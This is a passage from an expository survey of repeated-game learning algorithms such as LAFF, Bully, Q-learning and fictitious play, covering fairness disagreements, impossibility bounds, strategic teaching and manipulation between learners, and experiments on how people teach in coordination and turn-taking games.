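They also simulated a population in which successful algorithms became more common. On average over 1,000 runs, LAFF took over the whole population. They measured success by an algorithm's average payoff in its worse player position, which favours algorithms that do about equally well in both. They chose this measure because a user may not know in advance which position the program will play.

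### Does the other side know?

LAFF's punishment can deter a bully only if the bully or its designer can respond to it. A program that always holds firm will not change during the match, however much it loses. Its designer might have chosen a different program, but only if they knew how LAFF treats bullies. Otherwise, LAFF loses 0.125 a round in Chicken without deterring the bully.

An opponent that learns can discover during the match that taking turns earns 0.625 and holding firm earns 0.5, so its designer doesn't need to know this in advance. But LAFF needs little deterrent against such an opponent, since it can often teach the opponent a target that suits LAFF better.

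The order in which the designers choose also matters. If Column's designer has already released a bully and can't withdraw it, Row's designer does better with a follower than with LAFF. In the tournament, Q-learning earned 0.655 against Bully, while LAFF earned 0.52. LAFF's threat therefore works only if its user is known to stick with it even when giving in would earn a higher payoff. Column's designer has the same reason to appear committed to the bully, so each designer wants to convince the other first.

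DiGiovanni and Tewari concede that LAFF sometimes punishes without a strategic reason. It does not follow any fixed opponent that leaves it with less than $V$, even if that opponent is also doing badly. Following such an opponent would not encourage imitators, since nobody would profit by copying its strategy. But DiGiovanni and Tewari think changing LAFF's experts may not be necessary in practice, because an opponent has no incentive to insist on an outcome that is worse for both players.

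### When both sides think they are being fair

Fairness looks simple in Chicken because the players' positions are identical. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied games in which they differ. In one game, two people want to go to a concert together. If both choose Bach, Row gets 4 and Column gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, they get nothing.

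Several impartial rules give different answers here:

| Rule | Share of rounds at Bach | Row's average | Column's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total payoff | All | 4 | 1 |
| Largest product of gains | Half | 3 | 1.5 |
| Equal gains over security levels (LAFF's rule) | Two ninths | 2.44 | 1.78 |
| Largest payoff for the worse-off player | None | 2 | 2 |

The last two rules are both egalitarian, but they measure gains from different starting points. Row's security level is 1.33 and Column's is 0.67, so LAFF's rule gives Row more.

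The choice of units can also change which outcome equalizes gains. DiGiovanni and Zell describe two friends who must agree on an outcome or get nothing. One outcome gives the first friend 1 and the second 0, while another gives the first 0 and the second 5. Equal gains require them to choose the second friend's outcome one time in six. If the second friend's payoffs are divided by 5, which doesn't change that friend's preferences, equal gains require a fair coin flip instead. Nash's product rule recommends the fair coin flip in both cases. Under the egalitarian solution, however, giving either player extra options never makes anyone worse off, which Nash's rule doesn't guarantee.

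Stastny and colleagues call a clash between such rules normative disagreement. LAFF would wrongly treat it as bullying. Suppose LAFF plays Row in the concert game and meets someone who always chooses Stravinsky because it gives both players 2. LAFF could follow, but its threshold is 2.44. It would therefore play Bach in two ninths of the rounds, leaving both players with nothing each time. Each would average about 1.56 instead of 2, although neither was trying to take advantage of the other.

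Two inflexible algorithms can do even worse. DiGiovanni and Zell discuss Foolproof Cooperative Learning, an algorithm that computes how long it must punish a deviation. If two copies aim for opposite cooperative solutions, each may mistake the other's cooperation for defection, and they may keep punishing each other.

Stastny and colleagues saw a similar failure in trained programs that each cooperated according to one rule of fairness and punished departures from it. The programs collected coins on a grid, where the moves that maximised the total payoff favoured one player. Scores ran from 0 for a complete breakdown to 1 for an ideal result under at least one rule. When the first program's rule was to maximise the total and the second's also penalised inequality, they scored 0.12. With the rules swapped, they scored 0.92, so disagreement wasn't always harmful.

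They then gave some programs a list of acceptable rules. Before punishing the other player, such a program checked whether that player's behaviour fitted a different rule on the list. If it did, the program picked a rule again at random from the list. The score of 0.12 rose to 0.91 when the first program accepted both rules, and to 0.69 when only the second did.

This flexibility brings back the follower's weakness, because a program that accepts either rule will end up using the opponent's favourite if the opponent accepts no other. Stastny and colleagues proved a limit on how far a player can avoid this. If each player keeps to its part of a different fair equilibrium and the mismatch leaves both worse off, neither can earn more than the lower of its payoffs in the two equilibria. When one player insists on Bach and the other on Stravinsky, the limits are 2 for Row and 1 for Column. A strategy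 that does better than this against players with other standards is not an equilibrium strategy, so an opponent can exploit it.

LAFF's user faces the same choice when setting the threshold $V$. Setting it to 2 in the concert game would let LAFF accept Stravinsky every time, but any opponent who preferred Stravinsky could then insist on it. DiGiovanni and Tewari acknowledge that a fixed threshold may prevent cooperation with people who have other reasonable standards, and they don't present LAFF as the best possible balance. They suggest adding teachers that aim for other kinds of fair split.

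Real bargainers have different standards. In a trading game described in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people made concessions to be fair, language models accepted most offers, and programs that maximised their expected gains often rejected them.

### Partial agreement

A player can compromise with an opponent who has a different standard of fairness. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposes accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also gets less than it would from a fair one.

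In Yudkowsky's example, two players face four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. Ann thinks 12 each is fair, while Bob thinks Ann should get 11 and he should get 13. If Ann accepted Bob's split, others would have a reason to adopt his idea of fairness. But Ann can safely accept 10 for herself and 11 for Bob. Bob then gets less than the 12 Ann first offered, so he gains nothing by claiming a larger share, and both still do better than by always defecting.

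A reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested wasting less by giving each player what the other considers that player's fair share. Ann would get 11 and Bob 12. In the concert game, a player who favours Bach and one who favours Stravinsky would get 2 and 1, the limits in Stastny and colleagues' proof. Another reader objected that Bob would then get 12 whatever he said Ann deserved, so he could cut her share without lowering his own payoff. Yudkowsky's version avoids this by making Bob's payoff fall at least slightly whenever he offers Ann less.

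*Cooperative Oracles*, a later post that turns the idea into a formal bargaining procedure, has an example we can use to calculate how much such a penalty lowers the players' payoffs. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma would get 1 each if both always cooperated, but each thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other deserves 0.8. For every point by which a player falls short of 1.1, it insists that the other get a tenth of a point less than 0.8. They end up with about 0.77 each. Without the penalty they would get 0.8 each, so most of the loss comes from their disagreement about what each deserves.

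## What can no such strategy guarantee?

LAFF's guarantee covers only the classes of opponent that its designers named in advance. Two simple opponents in the prisoner's dilemma show why every algorithm needs such a list. One always cooperates, and the other plays the grim trigger. The best reply to the unconditional cooperator is to defect in every round, which earns 5 a round, while the best reply to the grim trigger is to cooperate in every round, which earns 3.

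Both opponents behave identically until the player defects, so only a defection can reveal which one the player is facing. Against the grim trigger, a single defection limits the player to at most 1 a round for the rest of the match. Suppose the player defects at some point with probability $p$. In a long match, the player falls short of the best reply by at least $2(1-p)$ a round against the unconditional cooperator and $2p$ a round against the grim trigger. No value of $p$ makes both shortfalls zero. The best compromise is $p = 1/2$, with an average shortfall of 1 a round against each opponent.

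*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test scenarios for programs that learn to play with others, includes a milder version of this problem. One partner stops cooperating for good after a single defection, and another does so only after two. A player could defect once against the more patient partner without being punished, but doing the same to the stricter one would end its cooperation permanently. The recommended strategy is to cooperate with both. This caution loses little against the more patient partner because, with the payoffs used here, one unpunished defection gains only 2 points in total. Against an unconditional cooperator, it gives up 2 points in every round.

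The difficulty comes from opponents that punish a mistake forever, which most learning programs don't do. A Q-learner, for instance, keeps adjusting its estimates, so a player can usually repair the damage from an early mistake.

### A secret sequence

Crandall describes a much more demanding opponent. It cooperates for the first 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. If the player's moves in those rounds match a secret sequence, the opponent cooperates for the rest of the match. Otherwise, it always defects from then on. A player who knew the sequence could play it, defect in every later round, and average close to 5 per round. But after even one wrong move in the sequence, the player could earn no more than 1 per round after round 100. There are $2^{100}$ possible sequences, or about $10^{30}$.

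Crandall adapted this example from de Farias and Megiddo to put a lower bound on disappointment, the gap between a player's payoff and what its best expert would have earned if used from the start. If the highest possible payoff is 1 and the player's security level is $v$, no algorithm can guarantee an average disappointment below $1-v$. In Crandall's prisoner's dilemma, where $v=0.2$, the bound is 0.8.

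The proof assumes that one of the player's experts happens to play the secret sequence and that the player has almost no chance of picking that expert. With few experts, the player could pick one at random and stay with it. With twelve, the player's expected disappointment would then be about 0.73, so the full 0.8 applies only when there are too many experts for guessing to help.

Crandall also proved that an expert algorithm with no disappointment would satisfy all three of Powers and Shoham's requirements if its experts included a suitable one for each. Because of the bound, nobody can build such an algorithm for arbitrary opponents. Few opponents are likely to require a 100-move password, although a team of programs could use a short opening sequence to recognise one another.

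### Partners who always forgive

Loftin and Oliehoek proved that learning can fail even when a player's partner always forgives early mistakes. In their main example, Ann and Bob each choose a number from 1 to $N$ in every round, and Ann gets 1 if the numbers match and 0 otherwise. She has $N$ experts, each of which repeats one number.

Earlier guarantees, including one by de Farias and Megiddo, required what Loftin and Oliehoek call a *flexible* partner. After any history, if Ann follows expert $e$ for $s$ rounds, her average payoff $\bar r_s$ must approach a fixed value $\mu_e$ at a minimum speed:

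$$\mathbb{E}\,\lvert \bar r_s-\mu_e\rvert\le c\,s^{-r},\qquad r>\tfrac14.$$

The constants $c$ and $r$ are the same for every history, so Ann can choose in advance a trial length that will give her a good estimate of any expert's value, however the match has gone so far.

Fictitious play isn't flexible. Suppose Bob uses it, and Ann chooses 1 for the first 1,000 rounds and then switches to 2. Bob responds to her whole record, so he keeps choosing 1 until she has chosen 2 about 1,000 times. If she tries 2 for only 500 rounds, she will conclude that it earns nothing, when in the long run it would give her a payoff of 1 per round. If she had first chosen 1 for a million rounds, she would have to try 2 for about a million rounds.

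Loftin and Oliehoek therefore considered a weaker condition. A partner is *open-ended* if each expert, followed forever, earns the same long-run average payoff from any starting point. Fictitious play meets this condition when each expert repeats one move and the players have the same payoffs. Grim trigger doesn't, because the value of cooperating with it depends on whether the player has already defected.

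Their theorem applies to the number-matching game with $N\ge3$. For every learning algorithm that Ann might use, there is an open-ended partner against whom her average payoff falls short of her best expert's by at least

$$\frac12\left(\frac{N-2}{N}-\delta\right)^2,$$

where $\delta$ can be as small as one likes. The shortfall is about 0.06 with three numbers and 0.32 with ten, and it approaches 0.5 as $N$ grows.

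In the proof, Bob knows Ann's algorithm in full. By default, he chooses numbers at random, so she earns $1/N$ a round and learns nothing from his choices.

Suppose that Ann's algorithm always eventually settles on one number. Bob works out a round by which she will almost certainly have settled, and the number she is least likely to settle on. He plays at random until that round. After that, he chooses the unlikely number whenever Ann chose it in the previous round, and otherwise keeps playing at random. Ann could earn 1 a round by repeating that number, but she has probably settled on another one and sees no reason to change. With ten numbers, she loses about 0.8 a round.

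Now suppose Ann's algorithm never stops switching. Each time she takes up a number, Bob calculates how long she is likely to keep it. He plays at random for that long, then starts to match her. Every number would earn her 1 a round if she stayed with it, but she nearly always leaves before the matching begins. With ten numbers, she earns about 0.9 a round less than she would by staying.

Some algorithms may settle in one match and keep switching in another. Bob can then use whichever trap is more likely to work, so the general bound is lower than the bound for either case.

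If Ann's algorithm settles in some cases but not in others, Bob's calculation might never finish, so the general theorem includes partners that no computer could run. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some program could learn successfully with every open-ended partner that is also a program. But most published learning algorithms either always settle or never do, and a program can play Bob's part against those.

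The theorem depends on a partner who knows when the learner will give up and can keep lengthening the necessary trial. Ordinary learners don't deliberately prolong the trial this way. Against fictitious play, Ann only needs to pick a number and stay with it until Bob follows. The theorem shows that forgiveness alone is too weak an assumption to support a guarantee, but common learners may still be teachable.

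Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that a partner adapts only when it has a reason to. For example, a partner who is certain that Ann will always choose 1 has no reason to run a complicated program that reacts to other choices, because always choosing 1 is simpler and earns as much. They leave designing a learner based on this idea to later work.

### When the learner becomes the pupil

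A player may be unable to learn the best reply to every opponent, and Schipper's theorem on strategic teaching shows that many learning rules can't guarantee protection from manipulation either. The theorem concerns *uncoupled* rules, which ignore the opponent's payoffs. These rules are appealing because a player often can't observe what its opponent wants.

Schipper's main example resembles two firms choosing how much to produce. Each cell gives Firm 1's profit, then Firm 2's.

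| | Firm 2: low output | Firm 2: medium output |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1: medium output | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| Firm 1: high output | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Medium output is better for Firm 1 whatever Firm 2 does, so the only equilibrium of a single round is for both to choose medium and earn 13.

Now suppose Firm 1 earned 17 and 14 from high output instead of 15 and 9. High output would then always be better for Firm 1, and the only equilibrium would be for Firm 1 to choose high and Firm 2 to choose low. Firm 2's payoffs are the same in both games, so if it uses an uncoupled rule, it can't tell which game it is in except from Firm 1's moves.

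Firm 1 can therefore behave in the original game as it would have in the changed one. If the learning rule reaches equilibrium in every game, it leads Firm 2 to choose low output. Firm 1 then gets 15 instead of 13, and Firm 2 gets 7 instead of 13.

Schipper extends this trick to nearly every two-player game with an equilibrium in which neither player randomises. In each, some change to the teacher's payoffs would make the Stackelberg leader's preferred outcome the only equilibrium. The teacher secures at least the leader's payoff on average by acting as if it had those changed payoffs.

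The average hides large differences between games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a Stackelberg leader defects and gets 1, the same as in the ordinary equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the teacher any gain there. In Chicken, the leader gets 3.5, which is 2 more than in the equilibrium where it gives way. Schipper's average also assumes that every payoff table is equally likely, although the games that people and programs play are not a random sample. And because it uses long-run payoffs, it doesn't show how many rounds the teaching takes.

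Exceptions include games in which each player has a best move whatever the other does, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and games in which a single outcome is best for both players. For each class, Schipper shows that there is an uncoupled rule that reaches equilibrium and that neither player would gain by abandoning. But a player can rely on this only if it knows in advance that it will face only games of that class.

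The pupil's weakness comes from having to reach equilibrium in every game without using the opponent's payoffs. The theorem also covers uncoupled rules, which ignore those payoffs, when they approach correlated equilibrium, a looser standard in which a shared signal may coordinate the players' moves. It doesn't strictly cover Q-learning and fictitious play, which are uncoupled but don't always reach equilibrium, though Bully still exploited Q-learners. Nor does it cover algorithms that use the opponent's payoffs, such as SPaM, S++ and LAFF.

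### How much a teacher can extract

A teacher can sometimes get a higher payoff than a Stackelberg leader by changing its behaviour during the match. *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games* (Overman, 2026) gives a small example in which the teacher chooses between "train" and "harvest" and the pupil chooses between Left and Right. Training gives the teacher nothing but gives the pupil 1 for choosing Right. Harvesting gives the teacher 1 if the pupil chooses Right, and always gives the pupil nothing.

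The pupil starts with no preference and gradually shifts towards the move with the higher total payoff so far. At one of the learning speeds that Overman's formula covers, the teacher does best by training the pupil for about 20% of the match and exploiting that training for the rest. This earns the teacher about 0.55 on average, while no fixed mixture of the two moves earns more than 0.5.

According to Overman, earlier researchers found that a teacher can gain a lasting advantage of this kind over "mean-based" learners, which favour whichever move has the best average record. A learner with low swap regret can still end up following the teacher, but it gives the teacher little extra. Swap regret measures how much more a player could have earned by replacing every use of one move with another, with a separate replacement allowed for each move.

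Finding the best teaching plan may also be impractical, even if the teacher knows the pupil's learning rule exactly. Overman proves that no efficient algorithm can always estimate the teacher's highest possible total payoff to within 0.1, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This holds even for a class of games whose equilibria are easy to compute, and even if the teacher must use the same mixture of moves throughout. The difficulty depends on the pupil having many moves. When each player has only two moves, as in the prisoner's dilemma or Chicken, the teacher never needs to switch more than once, so the difficulty does not arise.

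### Learning rules that aim for the best joint outcome

A more cooperative learning rule may not be safer. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) studies rules that lead a group to the outcome with the highest total payoff when everyone follows them. The rules are *completely uncoupled*, meaning each player sees only its own past moves and payoffs. Engineers would like to use them in systems such as wind farms, where each turbine slows the wind for the turbines behind it and nobody has an accurate model of the whole farm.

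One such rule gives every player a mood. A content player repeats its usual move, apart from rare experiments. If its payoff changes, it will probably become discontent and start choosing at random. A discontent player that receives a payoff $u$ becomes content with its latest move with probability $\epsilon^{1-u}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small number and all payoffs are below 1.

In Shah and Marden's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 0.5 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. A lone defector gets 0.8 and the other player gets 0. With $\epsilon=0.01$, two discontent players both become content with probability 1% if they happen to cooperate, about 0.4% if only one defects, and about 0.06% if both defect. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the ratios between these probabilities grow, and the players spend almost all their time cooperating.

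A selfish player can exploit this by following the same rule with distorted payoffs. It treats 0.8 as 0.9, 0.5 as 0.02 and 0.2 as 0.01, so it is rarely content unless it defects alone.

| Outcome | Real total payoff | Total with the selfish player's payoffs distorted |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| The selfish player defects alone | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| The other player defects alone | 0.80 | 0.80 |
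| Both defect | 0.40 | 0.21 |

The rule now leads to the outcome where only the selfish player defects. That player gets 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the other gets nothing.

Shah and Marden prove that every completely uncoupled rule has this weakness if it finds the highest total payoff in all "interdependent" games. In these games, every group of players can affect the payoff of someone outside the group. The honest players can't tell distorted payoffs from real ones, so they help maximise a false total.

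These rules can also fail when one player is faulty. If one player in the prisoner's dilemma is stuck on cooperation, the other's payoff depends only on its own move, so it learns to defect, and the total payoff falls from 1 to 0.8. Shah and Marden prove that when one player is stuck on a single move or chooses at random, no completely uncoupled rule finds the best joint outcome in every interdependent game.

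They suggest that players may need to communicate or coordinate, partly because they can't otherwise detect a deviator. But seeing each other's moves wouldn't be enough to stop the selfish player, because the proof also holds when moves are public and payoffs are private. A player who can distort its payoffs in private can also lie about them when communicating.

SPaM, S++ and LAFF avoid this problem because they start with both players' payoffs, although someone has to supply the correct ones. Tit-for-tat doesn't look for the highest total payoff in every game, so an opponent can't mislead it by pretending to have different payoffs.

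### Opponents whose memories fade

Guarantees become possible again if an early mistake can't shape the opponent's behaviour forever. Liu and colleagues found that limiting the opponent's memory to a few rounds doesn't always ensure this.

In one example, the opponent in a prisoner's dilemma has two extra moves, which it uses only as signals in the first round. In round 2, it copies the player's first move after one signal and does the opposite after the other. From round 3 on, it repeats its own previous move. The signal and the player's first move therefore determine whether the opponent cooperates or defects for the rest of the match, but the player has to move before seeing the signal. An opponent that knows the player's strategy can choose the signal that makes permanent defection at least as likely as permanent cooperation.

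This opponent bases each move only on the previous round. That round includes its own move, so it can still respond to a defection by defecting forever.

Liu and colleagues measure success by repeated policy regret, which compares the player with an alternative strategy. They prove that this alternative can't be free to change at will either. If it were, it could call every coin toss correctly with hindsight, while a real player would be wrong half the time.

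They then give an algorithm whose average regret falls below any chosen $\epsilon$ in a long enough match, under three conditions:

- The opponent's moves depend on no more than a fixed number of recent rounds.
- After every history, the opponent makes each of its moves with at least some minimum probability.
- The opponent's rule changes slowly, so that the total amount of change grows more slowly than the match.

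The player and the alternative strategy must also satisfy the first two conditions, and the alternative must also change slowly. The required match length is roughly proportional to the total change divided by $\epsilon^4$, so for a given amount of change, halving $\epsilon$ requires a match about sixteen times as long.

The minimum probability prevents permanent grudges. A grim-trigger player that looks only at the last round and makes a random move 5% of the time will eventually return to cooperation by accident. Tit-for-tat with occasional random moves also meets all three conditions.

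Fictitious play doesn't qualify, because it uses the whole history of play and normally doesn't randomise. A Q-learner that explores plays every move some of the time, but its preferred move can change abruptly, so it qualifies only if such changes become rare.

Liu and colleagues also have a simpler algorithm for opponents whose rules may change quickly. It minimises a weaker kind of regret, which considers changing the player's strategy in only one round at a time. The guarantee requires the opponent to react very little to past play, so there is little point in rewarding or punishing them. In a two-player game, the probability of each move after one history must be at least seven eighths of its probability after any other. For example, an opponent who cooperates 80% of the time after good treatment would have to cooperate at least 77% of the time after bad treatment.

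### Advice that may be wrong

A player may also have outside information about its opponent, such as predictions from a model trained on past behaviour. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how a teacher can use such advice against a low-regret learner whose payoffs it doesn't know. The advice could be a simulator that predicts the learner's next choice, or an estimate of the learner's payoff table.

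Against some low-regret learners, a teacher without advice needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with its number of moves to average close to the Stackelberg leader's payoff. If the advice is a good simulator of the learner, the number grows only polynomially, even counting practice rounds against the simulator. The simulator must be accurate enough that the best plan against it is also nearly the best plan against the real learner.

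Advice of unknown quality is harder to use. Ideally, the teacher would earn close to the leader's payoff when the advice is good and still have low regret when it is bad. Handina and colleagues prove that this is possible when each player has two moves.

In the game where BullyMixed plays Up just over a third of the time, suppose an adviser recommends playing Up 36% of the time. The teacher can test this by playing Up 31% of the time for a while and then 41%. If the learner replies with Left at 31% and Right at 41%, its switching point lies between them, so the advice is close to correct. If the reply doesn't change, the teacher can reject the advice and use an ordinary low-regret algorithm.

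This test works only if the learner responds within a reasonable time. Handina and colleagues therefore assume that the learner's regret is low over every sufficiently long stretch of the match, as well as over the match as a whole. Some versions of multiplicative weights, a common low-regret method, meet this condition, but an ordinary Q-learner is not guaranteed to.

In larger games, no algorithm can always achieve both aims. A learner that needs low regret only over the whole match can mislead the teacher for long periods and steer it away from its best moves. Even if the learner must respond within a known number of rounds, checking the advice can take as long as finding the best strategy without it. If the learner needs 100 rounds to respond and each player has ten moves, the check can take on the order of 10,000 rounds.

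Handina and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for learners that respond within a known time. Their algorithm tries the advice it is given and returns to a low-regret method if the results are poor. The teacher using it earns at least as much as it would in some approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, the kind of outcome that two low-regret learners reach on average. With good advice, the teacher can earn more against some learners. In a simulated contest between park rangers and elephant poachers, the algorithm gained from correct advice and abandoned incorrect advice.

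The value of this guarantee depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only coarse correlated equilibrium is mutual defection, so the teacher can count on little more than its security level of 1. Perfect advice about how to lead wouldn't raise that figure, because the Stackelberg leader's payoff is also 1. In Chicken, where a leader gets 3.5, good advice could be much more valuable, but it would help the teacher get its own way rather than establish mutual cooperation.

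## Do people teach, and can machines teach people?

An experimenter can read a program's code to find out whether it is teaching, but has to infer this from a person's moves. The usual evidence is that a player gives up some payoff now in a way that makes sense only if it will change what the other player does later.

One way to find such sacrifices is to ask players, before each round, how likely they think each of the other player's moves is. A player who then makes a move that isn't the best reply to this forecast may be teaching. But experimenters usually pay little for accurate forecasts, so the answers are noisy, and cautious players may misreport their forecasts to hedge against a bad round. Cason, Lau and Mui (2011), in *Learning, Teaching, and Turn Taking in the Repeated Assignment Game*, avoided forecasts by choosing a game in which one move always pays more in the current round.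 Anyone who makes the other move gives up some immediate payoff, whatever they expect the other player to do. Generous players may also do this without trying to teach, so an experimenter still has to rule out generosity as the motive.

### Borrowers who build a reputation

Most models of how people learn in games assume that everyone is a follower. In *Sophisticated Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2002) instead assumed a mixed population. Some players are adaptive and respond only to past experience. The rest, called sophisticated, know that the others are learning, forecast how each course of action would affect them, and can therefore teach them.

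Camerer, Ho and Chong applied this model to a trust game in which one borrower meets a series of lenders. Each lender decides whether to lend, and the borrower then repays or defaults on any loan. The borrower earns more on any single loan by defaulting. According to Cason and colleagues, the analysis showed that borrowers were willing to give up this gain in early rounds to get later lenders to lend.

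Suppose the borrower gets 3 by repaying, 5 by defaulting and 1 without a loan, and that lenders stop lending after one default. With eight lenders to come, a borrower who defaults at once earns 12 (5, then 1 seven times), while one who repays seven loans and defaults on the last earns 26. Adaptive lenders lend because the borrower has repaid before, so the borrower gains by building a good record even when everyone knows how many rounds there are. Lenders who instead reasoned backwards from the last round, as in a prisoner's dilemma of known length, would never lend.

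### Players who act against their own forecasts

Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues (2012), in *Convergence*, looked for teaching between two people who stay together, using games with a single equilibrium in which neither player randomises. Some people kept making their equilibrium move although it wasn't the best reply to what they said they expected the other player to do. Pairs seemed to reach equilibrium more easily when one of them taught like this, especially if the other learned quickly. Because people chose whether to teach, pairs with a teacher may have differed from the rest in other ways.

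Terracol and Vaksmann (2009) found that people who kept the same partner were more likely to teach than people who got a new one at random each time. This suggests that kindness isn't the whole explanation, because a kind player could be just as kind to strangers, while a teacher who changes partners loses the benefit of teaching. Players also taught more when they had more to gain from their preferred equilibrium, and the more tenacious teachers led their pairs towards it.

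In a follow-up, *Learning and Sophistication in Coordination Games*, Hyndman, Terracol and Vaksmann (2009) varied the cost and the benefit of teaching separately. Between 30 and 40 people in Paris played each of four games for 20 rounds, forecasting the other player's move before each of their own. Each game had two equilibria, one where both players chose X and one where both chose Y, and both players preferred the X equilibrium. The table gives the payoffs of the first player, Row. The last column shows how often Row chose X when Y was the best reply to Row's forecast.

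| Game | Both X | Only Row X | Only Column X | Both Y | Chose X against own forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large benefit, low cost | 40 | 8 | 39 | 12 | 51% |
| Large benefit, high cost | 40 | 0 | 37 | 12 | 38% |
| Small benefit, low cost | 20 | 8 | 19 | 12 | 39% |
| Small benefit, high cost | 20 | 0 | 17 | 12 | 26% |

In all four games, X is Row's best reply only if Column will choose X with a probability $p$ of more than 0.8. Below that, choosing X costs Row an average of

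$$\theta\,(0.8-p)$$

points in the current round, where $\theta$ is 5 in the low-cost games and 15 in the high-cost ones. If Row thinks Column is equally likely to choose either move, X costs 1.5 points or 4.5.

A larger benefit of teaching made Row significantly more likely to choose X against the forecast, whether the cost was low or high. A lower cost had a weaker effect, significant only at the 10% level when the benefit was large and not significant when the benefit was small.

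Carelessness can't explain these choices, because Row players hardly ever made the opposite mistake of choosing Y when X was the best reply, even though they would have lost at most 3 points by doing so. Kindness doesn't explain them well either. The two games in which Row loses little by choosing X have the same loss for Row and the same gain for Column. They differ only in how much Row gets once both players choose X, yet Row chose X against the forecast much more often when that payoff was 40 than when it was 20.

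### Why a fast learner is worth teaching

Hyndman and colleagues described a learner by how quickly it forgets. The learner's forecast is a weighted average of the other player's past moves, in which each round counts $\gamma$ times as much as the round after it. Only the last round counts when $\gamma=0$, and all rounds count equally when $\gamma=1$, as in fictitious play.

Suppose both players have chosen Y for five rounds and Row now switches to X. Column will follow once its forecast of X reaches 0.8. This takes one round if $\gamma=0$, three if $\gamma=0.5$, and 20 if $\gamma=1$, which is more than the 15 rounds left in the match.

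In the game with the large benefit and low cost, Row loses 4 points in each of these rounds, because it gets 8 instead of 12. Success then raises its payoff by 28 points a round, so one round of success more than makes up for a three-round lesson. In the game with the small benefit and high cost, Row loses 36 points in a three-round lesson and gains only 8 points a round from success, so it needs five more rounds to recover the loss.

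Hyndman and colleagues also estimated how much people valued future payoffs. They assumed that a player maximises the current payoff plus future payoffs, discounted by a factor $\delta$ per round. A purely adaptive player has $\delta=0$. For Row players, the estimates ranged from 0.11 to 0.23 in the three games where they were statistically significant. These players therefore valued a point in the next round at less than a quarter of a point now, which is very impatient for a match that lasts about an hour.

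Even this much foresight improved the predictions where teaching was most attractive. In the game with the large benefit and low cost, the adaptive model had a mean squared error of 0.24, compared with 0.25 for giving each move a probability of one half. Adding foresight reduced the error to 0.19. Foresight made little difference for Column players, whose payoffs and incentives to teach were the same in every game.

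### Teaching strangers to take turns

In these coordination games, a teacher only has to repeat one move, as Bully does. Cason and colleagues studied a harder lesson, in which the other player has to learn to alternate. Two fishermen each choose between a good spot and a bad one. A fisherman alone at a spot gets its full value, and two at the same spot split its value equally.

| Version | Both at good spot | Alone at good spot | Alone at bad spot | Both at bad spot |
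|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low conflict | 49 | 98 | 42 | 21 |
| High conflict | 60 | 120 | 20 | 10 |

The good spot always yields more points in the current round, so in a single round both fishermen go there. If they take turns instead, each averages 70 points in either version. To start taking turns, one of them has to go to the bad spot while the other is probably still at the good one. That fisherman gives up 7 points in the low-conflict version and 40 in the high-conflict version.

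The experimenters recruited 192 students in Hong Kong. Each student played either the low-conflict or the high-conflict version of the game in seven matches, each with a new partner. After every round there was a 90% chance of another round, and matches averaged ten rounds. In matches of more than four rounds, 40% of pairs took turns in the low-conflict version and 19% in the high-conflict version (p = 0.014). The rate also depended on whether the players had taken turns with earlier partners.

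| Who had taken turns before | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 20% | 7% |
| One player | 28% | 24% |
| Both players | 100% | 100% |

When only one member of a successful pair had experience, that person was the teacher in 29 of 42 cases. Turn-taking rose from 18% in the first match to 52% in the last two in the low-conflict version, and from 4% to 24% in the high-conflict version. Part of the apparent effect of experience may reflect differences between people, since those already inclined to take turns were more likely to gain experience of it.

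Successful teaching was usually quick. Typically, the teacher went to the bad spot in the first round and the partner went there in the second. Half of the successful pairs had established the pattern within three rounds, and hardly any abandoned it afterwards.

### When should a teacher give up?

Cason and colleagues assessed whether teaching was profitable by comparing average earnings per round in successful and failed attempts. In failed attempts, they counted the first player to choose the bad spot as the teacher.

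| Version | Teacher, success | Partner, success | Teacher, failure | Partner, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low conflict | 65.3 | 68.0 | 48.3 | 60.5 |
| High conflict | 65.5 | 69.1 | 54.2 | 69.1 |

In the low-conflict version, a player who never teaches can expect 49. If $q$ is the chance of success, teaching pays when

$$65.3\,q+48.3\,(1-q)>49,$$

which requires a $q$ of only about 4%. The actual success rate was 48%, so teachers were right to persist. In the high-conflict version, the alternative to teaching is worth 60 and the required success rate is 51%. Only 32% of attempts succeeded there, so people tried too hard to teach.

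Partners in the high-conflict version had little reason to learn. Those who resisted earned 69.1 a round, the same as those who learned to take turns. If a teacher keeps alternating regardless of the response, a partner who stays at the good spot earns 120 and 60 in alternate rounds, an average of 90, compared with only 70 for taking turns. Even in the low-conflict version, resisting such a teacher earns 73.5. To make learning worthwhile, the teacher therefore has to stop alternating at some point if the partner keeps resisting.

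For example, in one pair playing the low-conflict version, the teacher alternated for 11 rounds while the partner stayed at the good spot. The partner began to alternate only after the teacher seemed to have given up. A teacher like Godfather would have withdrawn the favour much sooner and lost less.

Few experienced players took advantage of patient teachers by pretending not to understand. In 110 of the 120 failed matches where just one player had experience, that player went to the bad spot at least once. Refusing to teach did not earn people more either. Among people who had already experienced turn-taking, those who never chose the bad spot in a match earned 56.4 a round in the low-conflict version, while those who chose it at least once earned 62.6. In the high-conflict version, both groups earned about 63.

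### People against learning programs

A person can also teach a program, though not always to cooperate. In *Rage against the Machines*, Duersch, Kolb and colleagues (2010) had people play computers that followed standard learning rules. Cason and colleagues report that people often taught the computers and could exploit every rule except imitation. The result fits Schipper's theorem that a player can gain by teaching many rules that ignore the opponent's payoffs.

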